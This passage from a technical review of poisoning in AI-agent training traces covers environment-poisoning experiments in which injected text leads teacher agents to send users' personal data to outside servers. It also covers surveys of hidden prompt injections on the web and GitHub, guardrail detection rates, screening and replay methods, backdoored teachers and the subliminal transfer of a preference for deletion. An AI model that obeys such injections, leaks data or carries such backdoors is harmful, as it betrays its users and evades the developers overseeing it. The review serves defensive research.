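A newer pipeline has a similar blind spot. Logeswaran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-Grained Evaluation*, had teachers attempt invented tasks on 1,000 popular live websites. Their software breaks each task into constraints, such as the city and dates for a hotel booking, and a judge model checks how many of them the current page satisfies:

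$$\text{CSR}_d(o) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[f(c_i \mid o, d) = v_i\right]$$

Here $d$ is the task, $o$ is the page, $c_i$ is a constraint such as "city", $v_i$ is the correct value and $f$ is the judge's reading of the page. The formula includes the page the agent reached but not the actions it took to get there.

The software keeps each session up to the first point where this score reaches its maximum. If an agent leaks data in step 3 and satisfies the last constraint in step 5, the training example includes the leak. The software would cut a leak in step 6, but only because it happened after the score reached its maximum. One of the two kinds of judge also reads the page's text directly, so instructions on the page could target the judge as well as the teacher.

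The method produced 300,000 training steps from 150,000 sessions by keeping the opening parts that two judge models agreed were useful. Only about 16,000 of the sessions succeeded completely. Logeswaran and colleagues describe the websites they used as safe, and they removed any that were inaccessible. They later filtered the data by how much of the task the teacher completed.

Other developers avoid live sites during collection. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) uses an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each built in six versions that imitate different periods of web design. A teacher completed 757 of 768 training tasks on them, following plans that people had checked. *TIMEWARP* judged each attempt with fixed rules instead of a language model, which text on a page could have manipulated. But like the scoring of *τ-bench*, the rules check only the outcome, so a teacher that leaked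 data along the way could still pass.

### The environment-poisoning experiments

Boisvert and colleagues tested attacks in which the attacker controls part of the environment during collection. On *τ-bench*, the attacker controlled a tool that appeared to handle compliance records, and used its output to instruct the teacher to send the customer's personal details to an outside server. On WebArena, the researchers added a hidden element to pages that the explorers visited. Its text described sending the user's goal to an outside address as an administrative requirement for using the site.

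The researchers collected the web traces with the NNetNav method, again using Llama-3.1-70B for every job. They then fine-tuned smaller student models on these traces and tested them with the same injected text in their input.

| | *τ-bench* | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
| Samples collected | 4,000 | 54,000 |
| Poisoned samples | 200 (5%) | 1,242 (2.3%) |
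| Attack success before fine-tuning | 17% | 41% |
| Attack success after fine-tuning | 100% | 91.65% |
| Task success before fine-tuning | 22.6% | 0.6% |
| Task success after fine-tuning | 43.8% | 16.3% |

The students became much better at their tasks while they learned to leak data, so a developer who looked only at task success would think the training had gone well.

The results show what poisoned traces do to a student, but not how easily an attacker could get that many in practice. Boisvert and colleagues report how many harmful samples ended up in the data, but not how often the teacher saw the injected text and ignored it. They also added an API-call action that the original NNetNav agent lacked, and the attack used it to send the user's goal to the outside address. They consider this action a natural tool for a web agent.

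### Whether this is only prompt injection

Boisvert and colleagues compare attack rates before and after fine-tuning to answer the objection that this is ordinary prompt injection, since the student follows malicious instructions it receives at test time. On *τ-bench*, the same text worked 17% of the time before fine-tuning and every time afterward. The rate on WebArena more than doubled.

But these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the poison, because fine-tuning on any traces can change how a model reacts to injected text. Let $r_{\text{base}}$ be the attack success rate before fine-tuning, $r_{\text{clean}}$ the rate after fine-tuning on clean traces, and $r_{\text{poisoned}}$ the rate after fine-tuning on poisoned ones. Then

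$$r_{\text{poisoned}} - r_{\text{base}} = (r_{\text{clean}} - r_{\text{base}}) + (r_{\text{poisoned}} - r_{\text{clean}})$$

Only the second term on the right is the effect of the poison. Boisvert and colleagues report $r_{\text{base}}$ and $r_{\text{poisoned}}$, but not $r_{\text{clean}}$. They fine-tuned some students on clean *τ-bench* traces for their direct-poisoning experiments, but they report only the task success rate for those students.

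The missing number could be higher or lower than the base rate. The untrained web student completed only 0.6% of its tasks, and a model that struggles to use a browser may also struggle to carry out an attacker's instructions. Clean training could make the student more vulnerable by improving its browser use, or less vulnerable by teaching it to concentrate on the user's task and ignore irrelevant text. The rise from 17% to 100% on *τ-bench* is large enough that the poison probably caused much of it. The evidence for the poison's effect is weaker on WebArena, where the untrained student already carried out the attacker's instructions 41% of the time.

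In these tests, the injected text also served as the trigger. In principle, an attacker could put a harmless phrase next to the instructions during collection, hoping that the phrase alone would later activate the backdoor in the student model. Boisvert and colleagues include a separate trigger in their formal description of the attack, but they did not remove the instructions in their environment-poisoning tests to check whether anything else on the page had become a trigger. They did use harmless-looking triggers in their direct-poisoning tests.

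This difference matters to whoever runs the finished agent because a filter for suspicious instructions is more likely to catch the injected text than a harmless phrase. The attacker can leave the malicious page unchanged and wait for agents trained on it to return.

The tests also don't show whether the students became more likely to follow injected instructions in general. If they did, one careless collection run could make an agent vulnerable to attackers who had nothing to do with the original page. The experiments do show that environment poisoning can turn an attack that works occasionally into one that works almost every time.

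### Injections already on the web

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion URLs in Common Crawl for phrases typical of prompt injections and checked the matches. They confirmed about 15,300 injections, including some from two search engines for internet-connected servers. In Common Crawl alone, 9,676 pages contained injections, or about 8 in every million.

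The largest group of these injections, with 8,894, is meant to disrupt AI systems, usually with requests for nonsense. Another 4,093 are objections to the reuse of personal information or copyrighted material, and 3,096 are meant to expose automated visitors. Only 13, on ten hosts, are meant to extract secrets or a system's hidden instructions.

Some of the defensive ones could still harm a training set. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 honeypots, which are instructions meant to make an AI visitor contact an outside address or otherwise reveal itself. The site's owner may only want to identify bots, but a trace in which the teacher obeys would look much like the data leaks in the WebArena experiment, and the student could learn the same habit from it.

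About 70% of the injections were in parts of a response that browsers never display, such as headers, comments and metadata. Many of these would not reach a teacher that reads the accessibility tree, the simplified description of a page that browsers produce for screen readers. The 4,608 injections in ordinary page elements are a greater concern. When the researchers loaded those pages, they could see only 236 of them. Styling hid 2,703, for example by matching the text's colour to the background.

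Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models, asking each model to summarise a page supplied in four formats. The highest compliance rate was 8%, for small models given plain text. Across all the models, the rate was 3.9% for plain text and 1.1% for HTML or a structured snapshot of the page. Plain text removes the clues that an instruction was hidden. But the lower rate for HTML does not always mean that a model is safer, because many small models failed on long pages before they produced any answer.

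These rates are far below the 41% for the untrained student on WebArena, but the tests differed. Khodayari and colleagues used generic instructions from the web and asked only for summaries. Boisvert and colleagues wrote their text for an agent with a particular tool and gave that agent a reason to use it. An attacker who studies a pipeline would be closer to the second case.

Some attackers appear to study the particular agents they target. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million issues, comments and proposed code changes on GitHub for text that people can't see but AI agents receive. They confirmed 2,281 cases of hidden text aimed at AI agents, only 43 of which were attacks on someone else's agent. More than half of these attacks targeted the project's own agents for sorting reports, reviewing code or running automated jobs. One in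 five named the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently looked at how the project worked.

One attack used a hidden comment in what appeared to be an ordinary bug report. The comment addressed the project's agent by its job and told it to use a real tool to expose an access token. An attacker could use the same approach to poison traces from coding agents.

When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models, one small, fast model complied in 19% of cases. None of the models complied after the researchers removed the hidden comments. Such attacks remain rare, at about one in every 3.3 million items. However, hidden text aimed at agents rose from 7.0 to 15.4 cases per million new issues and proposed changes in four months, mostly because projects were using hidden markers to coordinate their own agents.

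Google reports a smaller rise on the web as a whole, with malicious injections in the Common Crawl archive increasing by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It found little sophistication in these injections and no significant number of advanced attacks. Without the absolute number of malicious cases, we can't tell from the percentage how likely a teacher is to encounter one.

All three searches could miss attacks on trace collection. Google searched for known phrases, as did Khodayari and colleagues, and Common Crawl omits pages that require a login. An attacker targeting one company's teacher would also only need to alter the pages that teacher visits, which would barely affect a count across the whole web.

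### How well a teacher would resist

If the teacher ignores injected instructions, its trace won't contain the harmful action. The trace might even teach the student to ignore such instructions, because it pairs the malicious text with the correct action. Boisvert and colleagues did not test this.

Recent commercial models resist injections well in their makers' tests. The Decoder reports that attackers failed in all 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic used to test Claude Opus 5 in its own software. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that, among its agent safety tests, Opus 5 improved most on injection resistance. It later called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on an external injection benchmark.

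OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injections than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded more often through tools and outside content than through direct messages. A teacher collecting traces is exposed to those indirect attacks.

The true failure rate could be above zero even though none of the 129 scenarios produced a failure. If the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the 95% upper confidence bound on that rate would be about 2.3%. But they are not a random sample, and an attacker can keep rewriting a page until something works.

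The software around the model also strongly affects how often attacks succeed. Attackers hijacked Opus 4.8 in a browser 31% of the time before safeguards engaged, according to VentureBeat. In a coding environment, safeguards reduced the success rate of single attempts from 7.03% to 2.09%. A developer who connects a teacher model to custom collection software may not get the protections in the maker's own browser product, so that product's results may not apply to the teacher.

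The published pipelines also used much older models. Murty and colleagues and Boisvert and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, and Logeswaran and colleagues used Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B. Readers can infer little about traces recorded by these Llama models from results for Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

### How exposure and resistance combine

A rough calculation shows when resistance would be enough. If a teacher records $N$ samples, the expected number of poisoned ones is

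$$n = N \times e \times q \times k$$

where $e$ is the share of samples in which the teacher sees the injected text, $q$ is the chance that it obeys and $k$ is the chance that the harmful sample passes the filters.

In direct-poisoning tests on WebArena, 454 poisoned samples produced an attack success rate of 99.1%. Suppose that environment poisoning needs the same number, the teacher records 54,000 samples and the filters catch nothing. If the teacher obeys 41% of the time, like the untrained student, the attacker needs the text in about 2% of the samples:

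$$e = \frac{454}{54{,}000 \times 0.41} \approx 0.02$$

If the teacher obeys 2% of the time, the attacker needs the text in about 42% of the samples. If it obeys only 0.5% of the time, the attacker can't reach 454 even by controlling every page.

These figures don't establish safety limits. Boisvert and colleagues used a different trigger in the direct-poisoning tests, and 225 samples were enough for some attacks to succeed. An attacker could also write text that fools one teacher far more often than a general benchmark suggests.

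Collecting from more sites reduces the share of samples that each one supplies. If the teacher divides its time equally, one site out of 20 supplies about 5% of the samples, and one out of 1,000 supplies 0.1%. Using more sites may protect less if the total number of samples also grows, because a site with a 0.1% share of one million samples still supplies 1,000. It is unclear whether a student's behaviour depends more on the number of poisoned samples or on their share.

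### Pages that only agents see

The GitHub study shows that a person and an agent can read different text at the same address. There, the server sends both the same content, and the difference is in what the screen displays. A site could go further by detecting an AI agent and sending it a different page. An auditor who later opened the page in an ordinary browser would then find nothing wrong.

There is less evidence for this second method. Websites do try to recognise automated visitors, and Logeswaran and colleagues list bot detection among the reasons their teachers' sessions failed. A site that can recognise an agent and block it could instead show it different content. Google found one site that tried to lure AI readers to a separate page that never finishes loading, apparently to waste their resources.

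Khodayari and colleagues say that few publishers have adopted techniques for showing agents different content, but they acknowledge that their survey could not detect pages shown only to particular agents, because Common Crawl would receive the ordinary version. When they revisited the injections in ordinary page elements in January 2026, about a third had disappeared. Site owners may have edited the pages, or the sites may have responded differently to an automated browser. The researchers rechecked pages by hand in a normal browser window to reduce that uncertainty.

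So a website could plausibly poison a teacher with pages that nobody else sees, but these studies do not document a case.

### When the environment includes someone else's model

A training environment can also contain other AI systems. In reinforcement learning, developers sometimes download a ready-made agent for their own agent to practise with or against. *Fox in the Henhouse*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes how a malicious agent can use that role to install a backdoor.

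The downloaded agent behaves so that the victim earns rewards for bad habits, which the victim's training then reinforces. It takes only actions that the environment allows and never directly changes the victim's weights, observations or rewards. By corrupting 3% of the training data, the attack reached a peak success rate above 90% and cut the victim's total reward by 80%.

This attack closely resembles environment poisoning, since in both cases the attacker influences the training data by taking part in its collection. The result is a reason to list practice partners in the inventory of inputs. For example, a developer training a customer-service agent may use a downloaded model to play the customer. The attack might not work as well there, because a language model's behaviour and rewards may be quite different from those in the paper.

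### Choosing where to collect

Copies of websites give a developer the most control, because nobody outside can change them during collection and the developer can search them before the teacher browses them. However, a student may learn the peculiarities of the copies. Ishmam and Marino found that agents that read a page's text became brittle after fine-tuning on one version of a site. Training on several versions helped, and this is easier to do with copies than on the live web.

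A copied site can still contain text that other people wrote. Ishmam and Marino's shop uses about 1.18 million products scraped from Amazon, and their encyclopedia and news site use articles from public archives. If a product description is malicious, the copy is malicious too. But the copied text doesn't change, so one search before collection covers everything the teacher will read.

On the live web, a developer can limit the teacher to a list of approved sites. Popularity is a reasonable starting point for choosing them, because Khodayari and colleagues found injections less often on the 10,000 most popular domains. But job boards and shopping sites had higher rates even among highly ranked domains. An approved site can also carry text from people the developer has not vetted. In the Common Crawl data, 2,124 injections came from people who supplied content such as job advertisements to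 25 hosts, and GitHub lets anyone with an account open an issue.

A live page includes content from even more people. Anthropic lists embedded documents, advertisements and scripts among the places where a browser agent can encounter instructions. Advertisements were absent from the pretraining data that Graf and colleagues studied because Common Crawl saves a page before they load. A teacher using a full browser does load them, so blocking advertisements during collection removes content from one group of unknown people.

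### Controlling what the teacher reads

Removing text that people cannot see takes little work and is sometimes very effective, as the GitHub replay shows. It works well there because almost all of the hidden text is in HTML comments. On ordinary websites, the software also has to render the page to find tiny text, text that matches its background and elements that cover one another.

It is safer to remove hidden text while the layout is still available and then simplify what remains. Software that first reduces the page to plain text loses the information that would identify the hidden parts. Khodayari and colleagues found the most compliance when pages were in plain text.

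Removing everything invisible would also damage useful pages. A shop's basket button may be a picture with no visible label, described only in screen-reader text that the teacher needs to use the button. Boisvert and colleagues mention that injections could be hidden in such text. Cleaning also doesn't remove visible instructions, and tool output, as in the *τ-bench* experiment, usually has no visible version to compare it with.

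Dropping every page that matches a keyword filter would discard a lot of harmless material and still miss injections with unusual wording or in other languages. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub content for more than 3,700 phrases typical of injections and examined 123 possible injections by hand. They rejected 116, many of which were coincidental wording or discussions of security.

The original response and the exact text that the teacher received are both worth saving, whatever the developer removes. Murty et al. and Logeswaran et al. already save the page structure and a screenshot at each step. Comparing the page structure with the screenshot can reveal text that was in the teacher's input but not on the screen.

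### Limiting what the teacher can do

A teacher can't demonstrate an action that its software doesn't offer. The web attack by Boisvert and colleagues used the API call they had added, so a teacher without that call could not have recorded that leak. NNetNav's ban on logins and submissions has a similar benefit, although Murty and colleagues introduced it to protect the sites.

But the student then sees no examples of the missing tool, and a shopping agent eventually has to learn to enter an address and pay. One compromise is to teach such steps only on copies of sites, with invented customer data, and to use the live web for searching and reading.

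Removing one tool still leaves attacks that use ordinary browsing. In another direct-poisoning test, Boisvert and colleagues trained an agent to visit the attacker's website after a trigger, which it could do with normal navigation. The attack succeeded 69% of the time, but it was less stealthy because the agent abandoned its assigned tasks, completing only 5% of them.

A limit set in the prompt is weaker than one enforced by software. The sample prompt for the web agent in these experiments forbids navigation to unlisted sites, but the attack sent data through the API call instead. A network rule that blocks every unapproved address would cover both navigation and API calls.

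Blocking the connection protects the data, but the log may still contain the teacher's attempt to send the message. Supervised fine-tuning on that log would teach the student to make the same attempt. The collection software should therefore set aside any session with a blocked action, along with the page that preceded it.

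## Screening the collected traces

Some harmful actions will probably reach the log despite precautions during collection, so a developer should also inspect the traces before fine-tuning on them. A small amount of poison can install a backdoor, so a screen has to catch most of it. The guardrail models that researchers have tried on poisoned traces fell short of that, usually by a wide margin. Screens that judge whole traces have done much better, but only on artificial attacks, not on poisoned training sets.

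### How little poison is enough

Boisvert and colleagues looked for the smallest effective amount of poisoned data by adding poisoned samples to clean ones. They began with 4,000 conversations in which a teacher model had completed a retail task for *τ-bench*, and 45,000 single steps from web traces for WebArena.

| Test suite | Poisoned samples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| *τ-bench* | 40 | 0% |
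| *τ-bench* | 80 | 1.02% |
| *τ-bench* | 100 | 97.13% |
| WebArena | 225 | Lowest number with any success |
| WebArena | 454 | 99.1% |

On *τ-bench*, adding 20 poisoned conversations made an attack that rarely worked succeed almost every time. Because the rise is so steep, a small change in the trigger or the training settings could greatly change how many poisoned conversations the attack needs, so 40 may be enough to backdoor another agent.

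The amount of poisoned data needed for the attack to succeed depends on the model. With 200 poisoned conversations, or 5%, the attack success rate was 47% for a model with 3 billion parameters and about 99.7% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The smallest model reached the same level when the poison rate rose to 25%. Because the three larger models were already near 100%, the comparison doesn't establish whether the largest would need less poison than the others.

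A backdoor can carry over to tasks that the poisoned traces never covered, but a small model may need much more poisoned data for that to happen. After training on retail tasks with 5% poisoned data, the 7-billion-parameter model carried out the attack in 82% of triggered airline tasks, while the 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 1%.

Triggers written in ordinary prose worked much better than random-looking strings. On WebArena, at a 5% poison rate, a 100-token passage of ordinary prose had an attack success rate of 98.2%, compared with 8.4% for a random-looking string of the same length. Raising the poison rate to 25% increased the random-looking string's success rate to 59.0%, but cut the agent's task success rate from 21.6% to 11.4%, which a developer might notice. Attackers therefore have good reason to use ordinary prose, which is also harder for a screen to recognise as a trigger.

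### What four guardrail models caught

Boisvert and colleagues ran four guardrail models over the poisoned datasets. Each cell below gives the share of poisoned samples the model detected, then the share of clean samples it wrongly flagged.

| Guardrail model | Direct, WebArena | Direct, *τ-bench* | Environment, WebArena | Environment, *τ-bench* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.11% / 0.06% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
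| AprielGuard | 3.19% / 0.62% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.99% / 0.80% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.46% / 9.32% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard wrongly flagged 51.8% of clean *τ-bench* samples because it treated addresses and payment details as warning signs. The tasks are full of these details, which a customer-service agent has to handle as part of its job.

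The only strong result is AprielGuard's, which caught 69.3% of the environment-poisoned web traces. These traces contain the attacker's instructions to the teacher, whereas directly poisoned ones contain only a harmless-looking passage and a harmful action. AprielGuard probably detected the instructions, since it caught only 3.19% of the directly poisoned web samples. An attacker might avoid detection by rewording the instructions. On *τ-bench*, where the instructions arrived in a tool's output, AprielGuard caught 9.7%.

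The other two models found almost nothing. The researchers suggest that the injected instructions manipulated these guardrail models too, because they detected environment-poisoned data less often than directly poisoned data. But the detection rates for directly poisoned data were already below 1%, so the drop was less than one percentage point.

### How many poisoned samples would remain

If a dataset contains $n$ poisoned samples and a screen detects a share $d$ of them, $n(1-d)$ remain. To get below a threshold $n^*$, the screen needs

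$$d > 1 - \frac{n^*}{n}$$

The environment-poisoned web dataset had 1,242 poisoned samples. Detecting 69.3% of them would leave about 381, but Boisvert and colleagues report 372, which implies a detection rate of 70.0%. Leaving fewer than 225 would require detecting about 82%. On *τ-bench*, GPT-OSS-Safeguard would leave 158 of the 200 poisoned conversations, and leaving only 40 would require detecting 80%.

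Even if all four models were run together and no two caught the same sample, their combined detection rate would be only 75.9% on the web data and 30.5% on *τ-bench*.

The *τ-bench* result is more worrying because 158 poisoned conversations remain after screening, well above the 100 that gave a 97% attack success rate. The 381 remaining web samples fall between the lowest number that had any effect and the number that made the attack nearly certain to succeed. Boisvert and colleagues describe what remains as more than sufficient to compromise the model, but their thresholds don't show how often the attack would succeed against the web agent.

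No student was retrained on the filtered data, so these results are estimates. The thresholds come from direct poisoning, which used a different trigger from the injected text in the environment attack. Removing every poisoned sample would not reduce the environment attack's success rate to zero, because even untrained students sometimes followed the injected text.

Deleting clean samples also wastes good data and can raise the poisoned share of what remains. At the published rates, GPT-OSS-Safeguard would remove about half of the 3,800 clean *τ-bench* conversations but only a fifth of the poisoned ones, raising the poisoned share from 5% to 7.7%. The real outcome might be better, because the published detection rate includes only cases where the model flagged the turn that contained the injected text, whereas a developer might delete a conversation for a flag on any turn. That would remove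 more of the poisoned conversations, but still about half of the clean ones.

### Finding one poisoned trace can expose the rest

The arithmetic above assumes that software deletes the flagged samples and nobody looks at them. AprielGuard flagged about 861 poisoned web samples with no false alarms. A developer who opened a few of them would see the same injected text each time. They could then search the dataset for that text and delete the 381 poisoned samples that AprielGuard missed.

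This approach can work with a much weaker detector. Suppose there are 454 directly poisoned samples among 45,000 clean ones. A detector with AprielGuard's rates would flag about 14 of the poisoned samples and 280 of the clean ones. Someone who read all 294 flagged samples would have 14 chances to notice the attack.

Reading a random selection may also be enough. If a share $p$ of the traces is poisoned, the chance that $m$ randomly chosen traces include at least one is

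$$1 - (1-p)^m$$

With 100 poisoned conversations among 4,000 clean ones, reading about 120 gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one. With 225 poisoned web steps among 45,000, reaching the same chance requires reading about 600. Readers still have to recognise the harmful action, and a plausible excuse for it could fool them. In the *τ-bench* environment attack, for example, the data went out through a tool that appeared to be for compliance records.

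Software can search for the repetition. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, compared word frequencies in a suspect dataset with those in a reference dataset. On ordinary instructions and answers, this caught every sample containing a made-up trigger word, with no false alarms. Triggers written in ordinary prose would be harder to catch, although the same long passage in hundreds of samples might still stand out. On web pages, such a passage would have to stand out from menus, footers and legal notices, which also repeat.

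An attacker can respond by varying the wording, so that finding one poisoned trace doesn't reveal the others. That may weaken the backdoor, because the student has a less consistent pattern to learn.

### Why a single step is not enough

The same tool call can be legitimate in one trace and theft in another, depending on what the user asked for. A screen that checks only the call will therefore either miss the theft or reject the legitimate action.

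*AgentDrift* (2026) is a benchmark of 12,536 recorded agent traces with a label on every step. Each trace comes with what the benchmark calls world context, which includes a list of contacts and details of the user and their organisation. A screen can use this context to check whether a recipient in the trace is someone the user deals with.

Checking every turn separately also multiplies false alarms. In its tests of guard models, *AgentDoG* (2026) used a protocol that splits a trace into turns and rejects the whole trace if the model flags any of the agent's responses to the user. If the model wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns and its errors are independent, it will reject

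$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

of harmless traces with 20 such turns. Using the full trace avoids this, but not every guard model can take one. ShieldGemma accepts 8,192 tokens, while Boisvert and colleagues allowed up to 20,000 for their web agents.

Content filters still judge traces poorly when given longer inputs. According to *StepGuard* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 7.3 out of 100 on *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of complete traces labelled safe or unsafe. F1 is high only if a model catches most unsafe traces and most of its alarms are correct.

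### Judging the whole trace

The most encouraging result comes from *DriftNet*, in which Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained a network with fewer than two million parameters specifically for this task, using traces from *AgentDrift*, their own benchmark. For each step, the network receives a numerical summary of the text and four features that mainly indicate whether the action involves someone outside the user's known contacts. It considers all the steps together, decides whether an injection took over the agent, and labels the step where the injection entered and the steps that served the attacker.

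The test compared the screen with a crude one that counts things like outside recipients, outside web addresses and suspicious keywords. It used 1,722 traces of tasks that neither screen had seen in training, and 775 of the traces contained a successful attack.

| Behaviour in the trace | Crude screen | DriftNet |
|---|---|---|
| The agent serves the attacker until the end | 90.2% caught | 99.8% caught |
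| The agent obeys for one or two steps, then resumes its task | 11.1% caught | 98.6% caught |
| The agent obeys only after some harmless steps | 17.1% caught | 93.2% caught |
| All successful attacks | 57.9% caught | 98.5% caught |
| No successful attack | 10.7% wrongly flagged | 1.5% wrongly flagged |

The traces in the second row most resemble poisoned training traces, which have to complete the user's task to pass the usual quality filters. The crude screen missed nearly all of them, but DriftNet caught almost all. DriftNet also flagged none of the 218 traces in which the agent saw an injection and ignored it. Those traces are worth keeping because they may teach a student model to ignore injections too.

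If DriftNet did equally well on Boisvert and colleagues' datasets, about 19 of the 1,242 poisoned web samples and 3 of the 200 *τ-bench* conversations would remain. A developer with 10,000 clean traces would lose about 150 of them to false alarms, which is acceptable.

Real traces would probably be harder to screen. One generator produced all the training and test data, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain report that a simple lookup could tell attacked traces from the others with 86% accuracy using a regularity in the invented identities. The text summaries can reveal this regularity, but the four features cannot. DriftNet also needs a list of legitimate contacts, which is easy to supply for an office assistant but much harder for a teacher that visits a thousand websites. Its false-alarm rate was highest on web tasks, at 3.9%, apparently because ordinary browsing also involves unfamiliar addresses.

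DriftNet's 12 misses suggest another weakness. In nine of them, the step where the attack supposedly entered contained no readable instruction. Pinjari and Saint-Germain reasonably attribute this to errors in the generated data. But directly poisoned traces also lack such instructions, so they might be harder for DriftNet to detect than environment-poisoned ones. In 11 of the misses, the harmful action, such as freezing a bank card, stayed within the user's own systems.

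Developers can also have a general language model review each trace. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a pipeline that does this to check quality. The model must read the entire trace, rather than rely on excerpts or keyword counts, and give evidence for its decision to keep or drop it. A developer could also have the model check whether every action served the user. However, the model would read any injected text too, and might follow instructions in it.

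Both kinds of judge need the user's goal, and a goal written after the session, as in NNetNav, can mislead them. Giving teachers their tasks in advance avoids this problem and makes the traces easier to screen.

### Replaying a step without the suspect text

When a developer has recorded the traces in-house, the teacher is usually still available. The developer can show it the saved page again without a suspicious passage and see whether it still takes the action. If $\pi_\sigma$ is the teacher's policy, the influence of passage $s$ on action $a$ is

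$$I(s) = \log \pi_\sigma(a \mid o) - \log \pi_\sigma(a \mid o \text{ without } s)$$

If the teacher sends out the user's data with 90% probability when the passage is there and 0.1% probability when it is not, the influence is $\log(900) \approx 6.8$.

Text can strongly influence an agent's action without being an attack. A shopping agent clicks on a $27 lamp because the page lists it, so removing the listing would change the action. *CausalArmor* (2026) therefore looks for cases in which untrusted text influences the agent more than the user's request does. *AttriGuard* (2026) checks whether the user's task justifies a tool call or whether outside content drove it.

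*MELON* (2025) instead replaces the user's task with a neutral one that should need no tools, keeps the tool outputs, and runs the agent again. If the agent still makes a similar tool call, the instruction must have come from the outputs. For example, an agent that is no longer asked to buy a lamp has no reason to send an address anywhere unless a page contains an instruction to do so.

These methods were designed to protect running agents, whose users have to wait for any extra model calls. Screening collected traces can run overnight, and a developer could limit it to steps that send data, spend money or delete something. One would expect replay to work well on environment-poisoned traces, because injected text caused the harmful action.

 

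Replay works less well for traces from an outside supplier, since the developer may not have the model that recorded them. A trusted model could still read each recorded page and estimate how likely it would be to take the recorded action. Very unlikely actions would deserve a closer look, though many would be harmless mistakes or unusual choices.

A trace may be worth repairing once a developer knows where the attack entered it. *CoDeL* (2026) describes a training method that keeps the agent's actions up to the point where the attack changed its behavior, then substitutes a corrective response at a step where the injected text is present. The student model learns from an example of an agent resisting the attack.

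### Listing destinations and grouping traces by site

A much simpler check is to list every outside address, recipient and tool that received data, along with the number of traces that used each one. Boisvert and colleagues did not try this, but the attacker's address would probably have been near the top of such a list for their environment-poisoned web data, which had more than a thousand poisoned samples.

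The crude screen in the DriftNet study comes closest to testing whether checking destinations is enough, and its 57.9% detection rate suggests that it is not. But the screen scored each trace separately, so it could not detect that hundreds of traces had contacted the same unfamiliar server. A list of destinations would also miss attacks that send nothing out. Pinjari and Saint-Germain say that about 45% of the attacks in their data leave no sign that the crude screen's features could detect.

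An attacker can also disguise the transfer as a search request, as in the backdoor Zhang and Pei designed. The web address carries the encoded data, and many interfaces shorten addresses on screen, so the list should use the full addresses from the log. Encoded data is often legitimate, so flagging all of it would produce many false alarms.

Grouping traces by the site where the teacher recorded them could expose a malicious site even if the data is sent to varying destinations. If 2% of all steps send data out, a site that supplied 2,700 steps should have about 54 that do, with a standard deviation of about 7 assuming the steps are independent. A count of 300 would be an obvious reason to inspect the site, although the site might just have many forms.

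Grouping the traces by site and grouping them by destination reveal different attacks. An attacker who spreads 225 poisoned samples over 225 sites won't stand out in a count by site, but will stand out in the list of destinations if all the samples use the same server. To avoid both checks, an attacker would need many sites and many servers.

We found no published test of grouping agent traces by site to screen them. The closest work is *DebugLM* (2026), which trains a model to associate its behaviour with tags for the datasets it learned from. Developers can then trace an unwanted behaviour to its source and remove or filter that data. Giving each group of websites its own tag might help developers trace a backdoor after someone discovers it, but it would not reveal a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

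### When the teacher is compromised

A teacher model may itself have a backdoor. If an attacker puts the backdoor's trigger on a page, the teacher will take the harmful action, and the log will record that action beside a harmless-looking phrase. The resulting trace resembles a directly poisoned one, which guardrail models rarely caught.

If the trigger never appears during collection, the traces show only normal behaviour, and the backdoor usually does not pass to a model trained on them. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, tested six existing backdoors that made Llama 2 models answer harmful requests. As teachers, these models had attack success rates of 10% to 93%, but no student trained on clean data exceeded 6%. The researchers then designed backdoors specifically to pass to students, and these reached success rates of up to about 60%.

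Those students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry much more information than its written text. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of training, using teachers that refused almost every request containing a trigger. Students that learned from the teachers' written answers to general-purpose prompts refused at most 3% of triggered requests. Students that learned from the probabilities on the same prompts refused between 19% and 85.5%.

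A backdoor that slightly raises the probability of refusing even when the full trigger is absent would explain the difference. Such a small increase rarely shows up in written answers, but it always shows up in the probabilities. Web-agent developers usually train on recorded actions, which is closer to the safer case of training on written answers. However, the largest model in this comparison had about 4 billion parameters, and refusing a request is simpler than misusing a tool.

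### Traits that pass through clean-looking traces

General tendencies seem to pass more easily than triggered ones. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original demonstration of subliminal learning, in which a teacher model instructed to be obsessed with cats wrote sequences of numbers. Students trained on the numbers sometimes developed the same obsession.

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, found a similar effect in agents. They trained a teacher model to prefer deleting things, recorded its traces on tasks that required no deletion, removed every trace that mentioned a destructive action, and trained student models on the rest. In a test where tools actually ran, 33.9% of the students' sessions ended with something permanently destroyed, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for students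 of a similar teacher that preferred reversible actions.

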